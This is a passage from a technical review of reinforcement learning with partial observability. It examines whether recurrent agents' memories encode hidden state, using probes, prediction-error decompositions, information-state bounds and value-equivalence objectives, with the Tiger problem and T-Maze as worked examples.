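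An agent given the true state can also show that a task is feasible. In *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025), such an agent succeeded every time on all the benchmark's robot tasks. In one task that requires remembering a colour, an LSTM agent did better than a memoryless one when there were three colours, but both fell to nearly zero with five or nine. The failures therefore did not come from movements that were too hard to learn.

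They do not prove that the LSTM forgot the colour, either. In the mazes of Shchendrigin and colleagues, an agent that guesses among eight branches averages a reward of −0.75, while one that never chooses a branch loses only 0.20. An agent that has not yet learned to use the cue therefore earns more by avoiding the choice, and may never learn that the cue is useful. Several architectures had success rates of zero with eight branches, below the 12.5% that guessing would give. A success rate below chance reflects this incentive and doesn't show what the memory contains.

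### Hidden automata with a known best return

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) measured the agent's return and its memory separately in tasks where the best return is known exactly. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as it receives symbols. An episode is a sequence of T symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability c, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain, but never the automaton's state. The reward is 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

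In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent wins if the final count is even. It has to track the parity, counting the 1s that the environment produced as well as its own, and correct it when it gets the chance.

The state is a fixed function of the symbols the agent has seen, so the exact belief always assigns probability 1 to a single state. The study therefore tests whether an agent computes and remembers a hidden state, but not whether it represents uncertainty, which the Tiger problem requires.

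The best return follows from working backwards from the end. Let V(q, r) be the probability of winning from state q with r steps left, and let δ(q, a) be the state that follows q after symbol a. V(q, 0) is 1 if q is accepting and 0 if not. For every earlier step,

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

The first term covers steps on which the agent chooses the best symbol, and the second covers steps on which the symbol is random. In the experiments c was 0.5. With one step left in the parity task, an agent that controls the step can always win, and a random symbol wins half the time, so V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. V is the same in both states, so it stays at 0.75 however many steps are left. Random play wins half the time, which is 67% of the best possible rate. Allchin reports every return as a share of the best possible return, so an agent that scores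 0.67 on parity is doing no better than random play.

To read the memory, Allchin trained a linear probe to predict the automaton's state from the features the agent's policy acts on. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy on held-out episodes minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Allchin separately trained the same kind of network to predict the state directly, using the correct states as labels. A GRU trained this way was 100% accurate, even on sequences four times longer than its training sequences. Therefore, when a GRU agent's memory lacked the state, it was because the agent had not learned to track it, not because a GRU could not represent it.

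### How training and task structure affect the result

Allchin compared two standard algorithms for learning from reward, A2C and the usually stronger PPO. The table shows their results on parity and on mod-3, a task the agent wins if the symbols form a binary number divisible by three.

| Training | Parity: share of best return | Parity: probe gap | Mod-3: share of best return | Mod-3: probe gap |
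|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, five times longer | 0.67 | +0.02 | 0.95 | +0.34 |
| PPO | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |

Agents that had also been trained to predict the true state had probe gaps of +0.28 on parity and +0.36 on mod-3. By that standard, PPO had learned nearly all of the state on mod-3 and about half of it on parity. The probe gap rose where return rose. A2C's first result on mod-3 evidently came from too little training. On parity, more training did not help, but giving agents extra reward for moving to states with a higher V raised the probe gap to +0.30.

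Longer counts were harder for PPO agents. When the number had to be divisible by 11, the supervised network was still perfect, but PPO agents earned 46% of the best return. Their probe gap was 31% as large as that of agents trained to predict the state.

Allchin traces much of the difficulty to whether the task's automaton is a permutation automaton, which can be checked before any training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Parity is an example, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them unchanged, so the agent can never safely forget an earlier symbol. If the task instead requires the sequence to end on a 0, the latest symbol alone determines the state, and the agent needs to know only that symbol.

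Permutation automata may be hard to learn because random symbols hide the effect of early actions on the reward. In the parity task, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. With ten steps left, an early action affects the outcome only if the agent controls all ten, which happens about once in a thousand episodes. This assumes that the agent's later choices don't depend on what it has seen since the early action. An agent that has learned to respond to what it sees can avoid the problem, so random symbols may hinder learning early in training but don't necessarily make it impossible.

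To test the pattern, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. The probe counted as recovering the state if, averaged over the five agents, it closed at least half the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. A return counted as high if it was at least 85% of the best.

| Type of automaton | Number | State not recovered | State recovered, low return | State recovered, high return |
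|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The state was missing in 86 of the 103 permutation automata and in 20 of the 50 others. A nonlinear probe also failed to find it in 103 of these 106 cases. To check whether agents had failed the probe for ignoring irrelevant distinctions, Allchin merged states that had the same value and the same best actions at every point in an episode, but no automaton changed category.

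The probe recovered the state in 26 of the 28 automata with a high return. The other 2 were among the 106 failures. High return was thus good evidence of a sound memory in this sample, although Allchin stresses in the abstract that return alone does not establish one. The 26 of 28 figure depends on the sample, which deliberately included many hard automata, and on the tasks, which were limited to those where random play does clearly worse than the best policy.

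Return is weaker evidence that an agent tracks the state when a short memory can earn nearly as much. In a smaller study of language models, Allchin calculated the best return for policies that remember only the last few symbols. The task was divisibility by seven, with eight symbols per episode and the agent in control 80% of the time. Remembering one symbol could earn 71% of the optimal return, and remembering four could earn 96%. An agent at 95% might be tracking the state or just remembering the last four symbols. Only a sustained return above 96% would rule out the four-symbol memory.

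### Perception gaps and planning gaps

The probe recovered the state in 21 of the 125 automata with a low return. Allchin calls these cases planning gaps, because the state is decodable but the agent acts poorly. In a perception gap, the probe does not recover a state that the network could have represented.

Return alone does not show whether an agent's memory holds what the task requires. In a task where the sequence had to end with 1000, agents earned only 41% of the best return, although the probe gap was +0.62. In another, based on the checksum rule for product barcodes, they earned 18% and the probe gap was only +0.03. Across nine tasks on which agents were clearly below the best return, the probe gap ranged from +0.03 to +0.65. Over all the hand-picked tasks, the rank correlation between the shortfall in return and the probe gap was only −0.29. Lambrechts and colleagues found positive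 correlations between return and information about the belief, but they followed networks through training on a single task, so their results do not conflict with this comparison across tasks.

The language models gave more extreme examples. Before any training on the divisibility task, one model earned 21% of the best return, yet a probe identified the state with 87% accuracy, where chance was at most 20%. In one training run, the return later fell to 6% while the probe's accuracy was still 78%. These agents' low returns were therefore not due to the state being missing.

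To test whether the policy used the state, Allchin edited the memory along the probe's direction and checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed as the new state required. In seven agents trained with an additional loss to encode the state, it did so in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. In five agents with a planning gap, trained from reward alone on sequences that had to end with 101, the rates were 4% to 47%, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. Two of these five were no more sensitive to the state than to a random change, while the other three used it to some extent, so a planning gap can arise whether or not the policy uses the state.

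### Adding a prediction loss

Allchin first tested whether predicting observations could help agents learn the state, by training them to predict the current symbol as well as to earn reward. On parity and mod-3, this did not increase the probe gap and sometimes lowered the return. The environment draws its symbols at random, independently of the state, so knowing the state does not help predict them.

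Allchin then gave the agent an extra observation at every step. With probability β it was the symbol for the automaton's new state, and otherwise it was a random symbol from the same set. The agent could not tell which it was seeing. An added loss trained the network to predict this observation before it arrived. The table shows the results for divisibility by five, where PPO often failed. It also includes a version in which the agent had an extra symbol that left the state unchanged.

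| Condition | Share of best return | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.50 | +0.17 |
| Prediction loss, β = 0 | 0.50 | +0.14 |
| β = 0.1, no prediction loss | 0.90 | +0.38 |
| β = 0.1 with prediction loss | 0.93 | +0.47 |
| Reward only, with a symbol that holds the state | 0.89 | +0.27 |

With β = 0 the extra observation was pure noise, so the agent learned nothing about the state by predicting it. With β = 0.1 the probe gap matched that of agents trained on the true state, and higher values of β did not improve it further. Most of the improvement came from the observation, since agents that received it without the prediction loss earned 90% of the best return. The loss mattered more on sequences of 65 to 128 symbols, longer than any in training, where it raised the return from 61% to 80%. The results without useful observations are less certain, because each comes from only three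 agents, whose results varied widely. A separate set of five reward-only agents averaged 72%.

The symbol that holds the state raised the return almost as much as the informative observation did, but it raised the probe gap to only about half the reference value. An agent can use this symbol to stay in an accepting state once it gets there, so it may not need to track the count as closely. Agents with the same return of about 90% therefore had quite different amounts of decodable state, depending on which actions were available.

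### Whether popular benchmarks need a memory

Allchin chose automata to make the hidden state matter. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined whether it matters in 37 widely used scenarios where several agents cooperate and each usually sees only part of the world. They trained recurrent and memoryless agents ten times each and tested whether the recurrent ones earned significantly more reward. They also estimated the mutual information between an agent's history and its action, given its current observation.

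By this estimate, history influenced actions in all 37 scenarios, but a memory raised the return in only 16, so an agent can evidently use its history without gaining from it. However, the criterion for influence was lenient. The estimate only had to exceed the average obtained after shuffling the agents' actions within each episode, which could happen by chance even if the agents ignored their history.

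A further measure asked whether one agent's observations and history help to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate itself has seen. The results varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Memory raises return | Teammate's information helps predict actions |
|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving particles) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 (combat) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 (combat) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
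| MaBrax (robots with divided control) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (cooking) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 (cooking) | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Nothing is hidden from the agents in Overcooked V1, so none of its five layouts could have required memory. Excluding those layouts, memory helped in half of the scenarios. In the other half, a memoryless agent trained in the same way does about as well as a recurrent one, so a recurrent agent's high return is poor evidence that it has inferred anything hidden.

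If a recurrent agent does no better than a memoryless one, that does not prove that memory is useless for the task. Hanabi players cannot see their own cards, and their partners' earlier actions offer clues about them, yet the recurrent agents had no significant advantage. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the two training algorithms, which failed to exploit the recurrent networks. In one fully visible layout of Overcooked V1, recurrent agents earned 220 fewer points than memoryless ones, so a recurrent network can be harder to train even when there is nothing to remember. That difficulty could hide the benefit of memory in other tasks.

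Overcooked V2 was designed to hide information, and the teammate measure detects hidden information in nine of its eleven layouts, but the recurrent agents gained nothing from memory in any of them. Either memoryless play is good enough or the recurrent agents did not learn what to remember. Training an agent with access to the true state would help distinguish these explanations. If its return were no higher than the memoryless agent's, the hidden information would probably matter little to the return. If its return were much higher, the next step would be to compute or approximate the best return achievable from the observations alone, since some of the difference might depend on information that no memory of the observations could provide.

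## What prediction error measures, and when it guarantees a useful memory

An agent's return depends on its policy as well as its memory, and the reward that depends on memory may come only once per episode. If a network predicts each next observation from its memory, an experimenter can avoid both problems by measuring its prediction error at every step of a recorded episode. This doesn't require knowing the hidden state. Good predictions often require the network to infer something hidden, so a low error suggests a useful belief. Theory supports this inference under strict conditions, but a low average error on recorded episodes does not show that those conditions hold.

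### One-step, free-running and multi-step error

A predicting network has a recurrent update that produces the memory and a prediction head that turns the memory and the chosen action into a probability for each possible next observation. To measure teacher-forced one-step error, the experimenter feeds the network the real observations so far and scores its prediction of the next one, usually by log loss. The real observation then enters the memory, however bad the prediction was. Summed over an episode, the log losses equal the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the whole sequence of observations. One-step error therefore covers the entire future, though an important part of that future may carry very little weight.

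To measure free-running error, the experimenter feeds the network real observations up to some step and its own predictions after that. Small errors can then compound. Suppose a model of a deterministic world has a 1% chance of error at each step and, when free-running, never recovers from one. Its teacher-forced accuracy is 99%, but after 50 free-running steps only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its simulated episodes are still correct. In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe this compounding as one of the main symptoms of training a model to predict but using it to earn reward.

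Free-running error matters most for an agent that plans by simulating the future. An agent that acts directly on its memory always receives real observations, so teacher-forced error suits it better. Free-running error can also make a perfect model look useless. In the Tiger problem, a perfect model that starts from even odds generates its first report at random, and its later reports tend to agree with that one. They match the real reports only half the time, because the simulation receives no information about the real tiger's location. A fairer test would compare how often each sequence of reports occurs in simulation and in reality.

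Multi-step error measures how well the network predicts an observation several steps ahead from its current memory and the actions in between. Guo and colleagues trained networks to predict up to 30 steps ahead. Their prediction head learned to distinguish the real future observation from one drawn at random from the recordings, rather than outputting a probability for each observation. In visually complex environments, the memories encoded the belief most accurately when the head predicted far ahead and was given the intermediate actions. The memories also captured an object better the more it affected later observations, whether or not it would have mattered to a task.

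### What a log loss contains

The log loss of a prediction head splits in the same way as that of a probe, with the next observation O′ in place of the hidden state. For a history H, a memory Z and an action A,

average log loss = L(H) + I(O′; H | Z, A) + D

L(H) is now the unavoidable randomness in the next observation, I(O′; H | Z, A) is the information the memory has lost about that observation, and D is the prediction head's error.

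The total does not reveal the size of any of these terms. Suppose three agents in the Tiger problem have each listened twice and now predict the third report:

| Agent | Unavoidable randomness (bits) | Lost by the memory (bits) | Error of the head (bits) | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening accuracy 82%, remembers both reports, ideal head | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Listening accuracy 85%, remembers only the last report, ideal head | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.82 |
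| Listening accuracy 85%, remembers both reports, head uses only the last | 0.75 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

The first agent has nothing to improve, the second needs a better memory, and the third needs only a better head. Comparing two networks on the same data cancels out the unavoidable randomness. Training a stronger head on the frozen memory then shows how much of the remaining difference came from the head. But to measure how far the better network is from the ideal, the experimenter needs L(H), which usually requires the true model.

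Even a correct estimate of how much information the memory has lost about the next observation can understate how much it has lost about the world. The second agent lacks 0.07 bits about the next report but 0.21 bits about the tiger's side, because noise in the report hides most of the loss. As calculated earlier, whether opening a door is ever worthwhile depends on those 0.21 bits.

Squared error, which is common for images and sensor readings, splits into similar terms but depends only on the average of the predicted distribution. If a door is equally likely to be open or closed, the best prediction under squared error is a blurred mixture of the two. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their one-step frame predictor, although they also found the predictor better at capturing fine detail.

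### Predictions as a state

A memory that predicts everything observable can replace the belief for that purpose. In 2001, Littman, Sutton and Singh built a kind of model called the predictive state representation on this idea. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) derives it from "tests". A test pairs a sequence of actions with a sequence of observations, such as listening twice and hearing "left" both times. The test's prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions.

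Imagine a table with a row for every history, a column for every test and the predictions as entries. The table is infinite, but in many systems some finite number k of its columns determine all the others through weighted sums. The tests in those k columns are called core tests, and their predictions after history h form a vector p(Q | h), which serves as the memory. The prediction of any other test t is p(Q | h) · mₜ, where mₜ is a fixed vector of weights. After action a and observation o, the new prediction of a core test q is

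p(q | h, a, o) = [p(Q | h) · m₍ₐₒq₎] ÷ [p(Q | h) · m₍ₐₒ₎]

The numerator is the probability of seeing o and then passing test q, and the denominator is the probability of seeing o. This is Bayes' rule written using only observable events.

In the Tiger problem, let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. The probability of hearing "left" next is p = 0.85b + 0.15(1 − b), so b = (p − 0.15)/0.7. A memory that stores p therefore contains the exact belief, even though p is a prediction about the next sound and not about the tiger's location. More generally, a POMDP with k states never needs more than k core tests. Singh and colleagues also show that predictive states can describe some systems that no POMDP with finitely many states can, because their weights can be negative, unlike a POMDP's probabilities.

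*Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) states the key idea that anyone who knows the expected outcomes of all possible tests knows everything about the system's state. This is true only of the parts of the state that observations can reveal. If the reward is not among the observations, it may depend on a part of the state that no test detects.

### When prediction guarantees good decisions

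Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, state what else a memory needs. They call a memory z an information state if it meets two conditions for every history h and every action a:

- The expected reward given z and a is the same as the expected reward given h and a.
- The probability distribution of the next memory given z and a is the same as the distribution given h and a.

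The second condition follows from two simpler ones. The memory must predict the next observation as well as the whole history does, and it must be computable from its previous value, the action and the new observation. A recurrent network computes its memory this way by design, so only its predictions of reward and observations need testing.

A memory that meets these conditions can replace the history for the same reason the exact belief can. One-step predictions are enough because the recursive update chains them into predictions of any length.

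An information state can be much simpler than the belief. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a machine whose wear can be seen only by inspecting it. The belief is a distribution over all the machine's possible conditions, but an information state needs only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then. An information state can also leave out a visible part of the world that affects neither the reward nor anything that does. Predicting every observation is therefore a stricter requirement than good control needs.

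No trained network meets the conditions exactly. Subramanian and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for its approximate model, its expected return from any history is below the optimum by at most

2(ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the largest error in the expected reward, over all histories and actions.
- δ is the largest distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next memory, again over all histories and actions.
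- ρ converts that distance into the largest possible error in expected value. If the distance is Σ|p − q|, the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ρ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values in the model.
- γ is the discount factor.

With this distance, δ can also be the largest error in predicting the next observation, because the recursive update cannot increase that error. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the errors of all future steps. The factor of 2 is there because the model's value estimate may be too high for the chosen action and too low for the best one.

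### How loose the guarantee is

At γ = 0.98, the bound is 100ε + 98ρδ. The optimal values in the T-Maze of Lambrechts and colleagues lie between 0 and 4. If the model's values do too, ρ is 2 and the bound becomes 100ε + 196δ. Even with perfect reward prediction (ε = 0), this guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if δ is no more than about 0.0005. An experimenter who knows only that rewards range from −0.1 to 4 has to assume that values could differ by as much as 4.1/(1 − γ) = 205, which raises the coefficient of δ from 196 to about 10,000.

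Suppose a memory records the agent's position perfectly but not which way the sign pointed. Its next value can be predicted from its current one without error, so δ is 0. At the junction, the best estimate of the reward for turning north based on this memory is 1.95, the average of 4 and −0.1. That estimate is wrong by 2.05 whichever way the sign pointed. With ε = 2.05, the bound allows a loss of 205, but an agent that flips a coin at the junction loses only 2.05 on average. The bound is larger because it allows for an error of this size at every future step, and this error occurs only once.

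The looseness would matter less if experimenters could measure ε and δ, but both are maximums over all histories and actions, while a reported prediction error is an average over those in a dataset. An average excess loss of 0.02 bits per step over 50 steps could mean a negligible error at every step or a one-bit error at the step that decides the episode. If only one recorded episode in a thousand reaches the junction, a one-bit error there adds 0.001 bits to the average loss per episode. The dataset can omit histories that no sensible policy would produce, but it must cover those that a good policy would reach, even when they involve actions the recorded agent rarely tried.

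Wei and colleagues quote a related bound that does use an average. It limits the error in a policy's estimated return when the agent observes the world fully. One term depends on the square root of the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured on data from another policy, and a second term grows with the difference between the two policies. Even if the second term is zero, with γ = 0.98 and rewards of up to 4, the average divergence would have to be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats a step to guarantee an error below 0.1. Neither bound implies that a model with a larger error will do badly, but a realistic log loss is far too large for either to guarantee that the memory is good enough.

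Errors in the learned model can also build up in the belief itself, even when every input is real, because each update applies slightly wrong probabilities to a belief that is already slightly wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove for one class of models that the expected belief error stays bounded if

(1 − κₚ)(4 − 3κₒ) < 1

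κₚ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states, and κₒ is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. In the Tiger problem, the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, so κₚ is 0. The two distributions of reports overlap by 0.15 + 0.15, so κₒ is 0.3 and the left-hand side is 3.1. The condition would hold only if the tiger changed sides with a probability between about 0.34 and 0.66 at every step, which would make old reports nearly worthless.

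The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent that believes its hearing is 84% accurate when it is really 85% will still become sure of the correct side. But when the hidden state persists, as it does in tasks that require long memory, this theorem does not guarantee a useful memory.

### A cue worth one bit and a noise worth five

In the T-Maze, forgetting the sign barely affects prediction. The sign only tells the agent which of two sides the treasure is on, so if a later observation reveals the side once, a memory without the sign adds at most 1 bit of loss to the episode, or about 0.02 bits a step over a corridor of 50 steps. In the version that Lambrechts and colleagues use, the cells beyond the junction look the same as the junction, so no later observation depends on the side unless the agent walks back to the start. If it doesn't walk back, forgetting the sign adds no loss,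 and a network could reach the lowest possible prediction error with a memory that leaves the agent guessing which way to turn.

The agent could also observe one of the irrelevant variables from the same study, a random walk whose steps are normally distributed with variance 1. Each reading has independent noise, also of variance 1. A simple predictor centres its forecast of the next reading on the newest one. Its error has variance 3 because it combines the noise in both readings with one step of the walk.

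A better predictor keeps a running estimate that combines all the readings. Let P be the variance of its uncertainty about the walk just before a new reading. The reading reduces this to P/(P + 1), and the walk's next step adds 1. Once the uncertainty settles, P = P/(P + 1) + 1, which gives P ≈ 1.618. The next reading adds its own noise, so the forecast has a variance of 2.618. The log loss of a normal forecast depends on half the logarithm of its variance, so the running estimate saves

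½ log₂(3 / 2.618) ≈ 0.10 bits a step

This comes to about 5 bits over the corridor, compared with at most 1 bit for the sign.

Suppose the prediction head sees the newest observation directly and the memory has room for either the sign or the running estimate. Training on prediction alone would keep the estimate. The network would predict better than one that remembered the sign, by at least 0.08 bits a step, but it would turn the wrong way half the time. With four such variables, tracking them would reduce the prediction loss by about 0.39 bits a step. By contrast, the GRUs that Lambrechts and colleagues trained to estimate the return lost information about these variables. A larger memory could hold both the sign and the estimate, but if no observation reveals the side, keeping the sign would not reduce the prediction loss, however large the memory is.

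The benefit of tracking the walk shrinks as the agent predicts further ahead. For an observation k steps away, the two variances are k + 2 and k + 1.618, and their ratio approaches 1 as k grows. If the experimenter scores each memory on one observation chosen at random from the next 30, tracking saves an average of only about 0.024 bits per prediction. If an observation after the turn reveals the side, remembering the sign still saves about 0.02 bits per prediction, nearly as much as tracking. This may partly explain why longer horizons helped Guo and colleagues, though they used a different loss.

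Treating the reward as another observation to predict also helps, since the reward for the turn reveals the side. The sign then provides 1 bit of predictive information in every episode, but this averages only 0.02 bits per step. A network with limited capacity would again store the noise instead of the sign unless training gave the reward extra weight.

### Objectives based on reward and value

Several training objectives are meant to make the memory keep what matters for reward. The most direct is to predict the value of each action. Predicting a single value for the situation isn't enough in the T-Maze, because an agent that turns correctly gets the same reward whichever way the sign pointed. The values of the two turns depend on the sign, but only at the junction, so the network receives no direct signal about the sign during the walk.

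Requiring the memory to predict its own next value supplies that signal. At the junction, the memory must hold the sign to predict the reward for each turn. One step earlier, it must hold the sign to predict what the memory will contain at the junction, and so on back to the start. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, call this self-prediction and show that about a dozen methods with different names pursue it together with the prediction of reward or value. If a memory predicts itself and also gives the correct optimal value Q(z, a) for each action, the expected reward follows:

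expected reward = Q(z, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)]

The memory is then an information state even if the network never trained on reward prediction as such.

Low self-prediction error alone does not show that a memory is useful, because a memory that never changes predicts itself perfectly. Self-prediction error is even harder to interpret than observation error because its target is the memory itself. In the Tiger problem, an agent that counts reports cannot predict whether its count will go up or down next, so it has a positive self-prediction error, while an agent with an empty memory has none. Ni and colleagues observed a partial collapse toward such uninformative memories in practice. When training could adjust the target as well as the prediction, the learned representations used fewer independent dimensions and the agents earned less reward. Holding the target fixed during each update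 largely prevented this.

Under bisimulation, two histories are equivalent if every action gives the same expected reward after both and leads to equivalent histories with the same probabilities. A graded version defines a distance between histories as the difference in expected reward plus γ times the distance between what follows, for whichever action makes this sum largest. In the T-Maze, histories with different signs are 4.1 apart at the junction and 0.98⁵⁰ × 4.1, or about 1.5, apart at the start. Histories that differ only in the irrelevant random walk are at distance zero. A memory trained to reproduce these distances would keep the sign and drop the walk, although remembering the walk would reduce observation prediction error more.

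Value equivalence applies the same reasoning to the model instead of the memory. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, which computes the value of a state under a policy π from a function v that assigns values to the next states:

(T v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

A learned model is value equivalent to the real world, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if it gives the same average result as the real world for every policy and function in the set. It can be wrong about anything that cancels out in these averages. Grimm and colleagues prove that when the available models are limited, the one with the best log loss may not be value equivalent even though another available model is. The choice between the sign and the running estimate is an example, if histories are treated as states.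 Grimm and colleagues also argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a system that mastered Go, chess and Atari games with a learned model.

Experiments by Ni and colleagues suggest that the best objective depends on the task. They added between 16 and 256 channels of pure noise to the observations of simulated robots. As the number of channels grew, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted their own representations. Agents trained on reward alone did worse than both, although they had no noise to predict. On 20 partially observable grid-world tasks with rare rewards, observation prediction gave the highest average return, followed by self-prediction and then reward alone. An agent can therefore be slow to learn relevant information when rewards are rare, even if its objective requires nothing else. Unlike the random walk,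 the noise in the robot experiments was independent at each step, so no network could have gained by remembering it.

### What each objective gives up when the task changes

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) says that value-equivalent models have the advantage of being able to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. This becomes a disadvantage if those aspects start to matter.

| What the network learns to predict | Needs the sign in the T-Maze? | Needs the irrelevant walk? | What may be missing if the reward changes |
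|---|---|---|---|
| Next observation | Only if a later observation reveals the side | Yes | Anything that later observations do not reveal |
| Optimal value of each action | Yes | No | Anything that did not affect the old optimal values |
| Bellman updates for chosen policies and functions | Yes, if the set includes those the task needs | No | Anything that matters only for other policies or functions |
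| Reward and its own next memory, or bisimulation distances | Yes | No | Anything that could not affect the old rewards |
| Its own next memory alone | No | No | Possibly everything |

If the reward in the T-Maze starts to depend on the random walk, a memory trained to predict observations already has the running estimate of the walk, so only the policy has to change. A memory trained on the old reward may have no such estimate. A new policy would then have to rely on the latest reading, whose error has a variance of 1 instead of about 0.62. To do better, the network would also need to learn a new memory update.

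A memory that predicts only optimal values can also fail after smaller changes, such as a lower discount factor γ. Suppose one history leads to a reward of 0.98 now and another to a reward of 1 at the next step. With γ = 0.98, both are worth 0.98, so the memory may merge them. If γ falls to 0.9, the second is worth only 0.9, but the merged memory doesn't record which history occurred. A memory that predicts reward and its own next state must keep the two histories apart, because their immediate rewards differ.

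Under value equivalence, the designer can prepare the model for more tasks by adding policies and functions to the set, but the model can then leave out less. With 100 states and four actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 degrees of freedom. If the set already covers all four actions in every state, each additional independent function lowers Grimm and colleagues' upper limit on the model's remaining degrees of freedom by 400. Once the set includes 100 independent functions, only the true model is value-equivalent.

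## Whether lower prediction error has gone with better beliefs and better control

Experiments on prediction error address two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether training a network to predict makes its memory encode the hidden state. The second is whether, among networks that have all learned to predict, the one with the lowest error has the best memory or earns the most reward. The answer could be yes to the first and no to the second, because prediction could teach every network the hidden state while the remaining differences in error come from details that no task needs.

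The relationship between prediction error and reward also depends on how the agent uses its model. A policy may act on the memory, or a planner may run the model forward on its own predictions to compare courses of action, including untried ones. Most measurements of error against reward come from planners, and some come from models that see the full state and so need no memory. These measurements are therefore indirect evidence about a recurrent agent's memory.

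### What a memory gains from learning to predict

Guo and colleagues studied the first question in four simulated 3D environments. They trained recurrent networks on recordings of a random policy, then decoded the agent's position and orientation from each network's memory. One network learned to predict the next frame, while the others learned contrastively, by distinguishing the real future observation from a random one. The table gives the decoder's log loss.

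| Environment | Next frame | Contrastive, 1 step ahead | Contrastive, up to 30 steps | Contrastive with actions, 1 step | Contrastive with actions, up to 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, fixed objects | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Room, random objects | 0.52 | 2.01 | 0.48 | 2.27 | 0.69 |
| Maze | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Natural terrain | 1.83 | 3.39 | 2.28 | 3.35 | 1.59 |

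Every network learned to predict something, but their memories differed greatly. Telling the next frame from a random one seldom requires knowing exactly where the agent is, so the one-step contrastive networks could ignore detail that the frame predictor had to reproduce. The training losses are on different scales, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lower loss means a better memory. Each figure is also an average of only two training runs. The room with random objects is almost symmetric, so part of the loss there probably comes from real ambiguity that the exact belief would also have.

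These memories capture an object better the more it affects later observations, according to tests in a small room with two objects. When the objects did nothing, the memories lost track of them once the agent turned away. When touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, the decoder's loss for the objects' positions fell from 0.164 to 0.086 for the contrastive network with actions, and from 0.148 to 0.108 for the frame predictor.

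*Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (Gregor, Rezende and colleagues, 2019) explains why training a network to predict one step ahead can work poorly in practice, even though it is sufficient in theory. In a realistic scene, the last few frames nearly determine the next one. The network can therefore reach a low error without using older frames, and training then does almost nothing to make it remember them. Predicting the distant future requires knowledge of the scene's layout.

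Gregor and colleagues tested this in a simulated city of randomly placed buildings, where a scripted agent walked between random locations. Decoders recovered the agent's position and a top-down map from its memory. Predicting further ahead improved both, up to a point, for every type of loss. The contrastive loss gave the most accurate positions but poor maps, while an expressive generative model, which can represent several possible futures, gave the best maps. They suggest that the contrastive loss gave poor maps because a precise location is enough to tell one moment of an episode from another, and two cities look different enough to tell apart without a map. Which objective produces the better belief therefore depends on which part of the belief the task needs.

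In the same study, adding the generative prediction loss to agents that learned from reward made them learn considerably faster in four navigation tasks and in four tasks that involved collecting food and building with blocks. Longer prediction horizons gave better predictions but did not raise the reward any further in the navigation tasks. Gregor and colleagues point out that permanent landmarks were visible in the distance in those tasks, so the agent may not have needed a map. They also found that the map became harder to decode when the agent and the model trained together, either because learning from reward disturbed the memory or because its encoding kept changing.

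Two experiments described earlier are consistent with this. In several tasks, the prediction modules of Kuo and colleagues brought the agent's bottleneck closer to the exact belief but made little difference to the return. Allchin's prediction loss helped only when the observations carried information about the hidden state.

### Belief states in next-token predictors

The clearest evidence that lower prediction error goes with a better belief comes from small artificial processes, where the experimenter can compute both the exact belief and the lowest possible error.

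In one such process, the symbols repeat the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a new random bit each time. An observer who does not know the current place in the pattern gives 0 and 1 even odds of coming next. An observer who has just seen 0 and then 1 knows that the random bit is next, and also gives even odds. A network that had the same memory state for both situations would predict the next symbol equally well. For the symbol after that, the second observer is certain of a 0, while a network with the merged memory would have an average loss of about 1.08 bits. One-step error summed over a whole sequence therefore penalises a network for losing distinctions that the very next prediction does not need.

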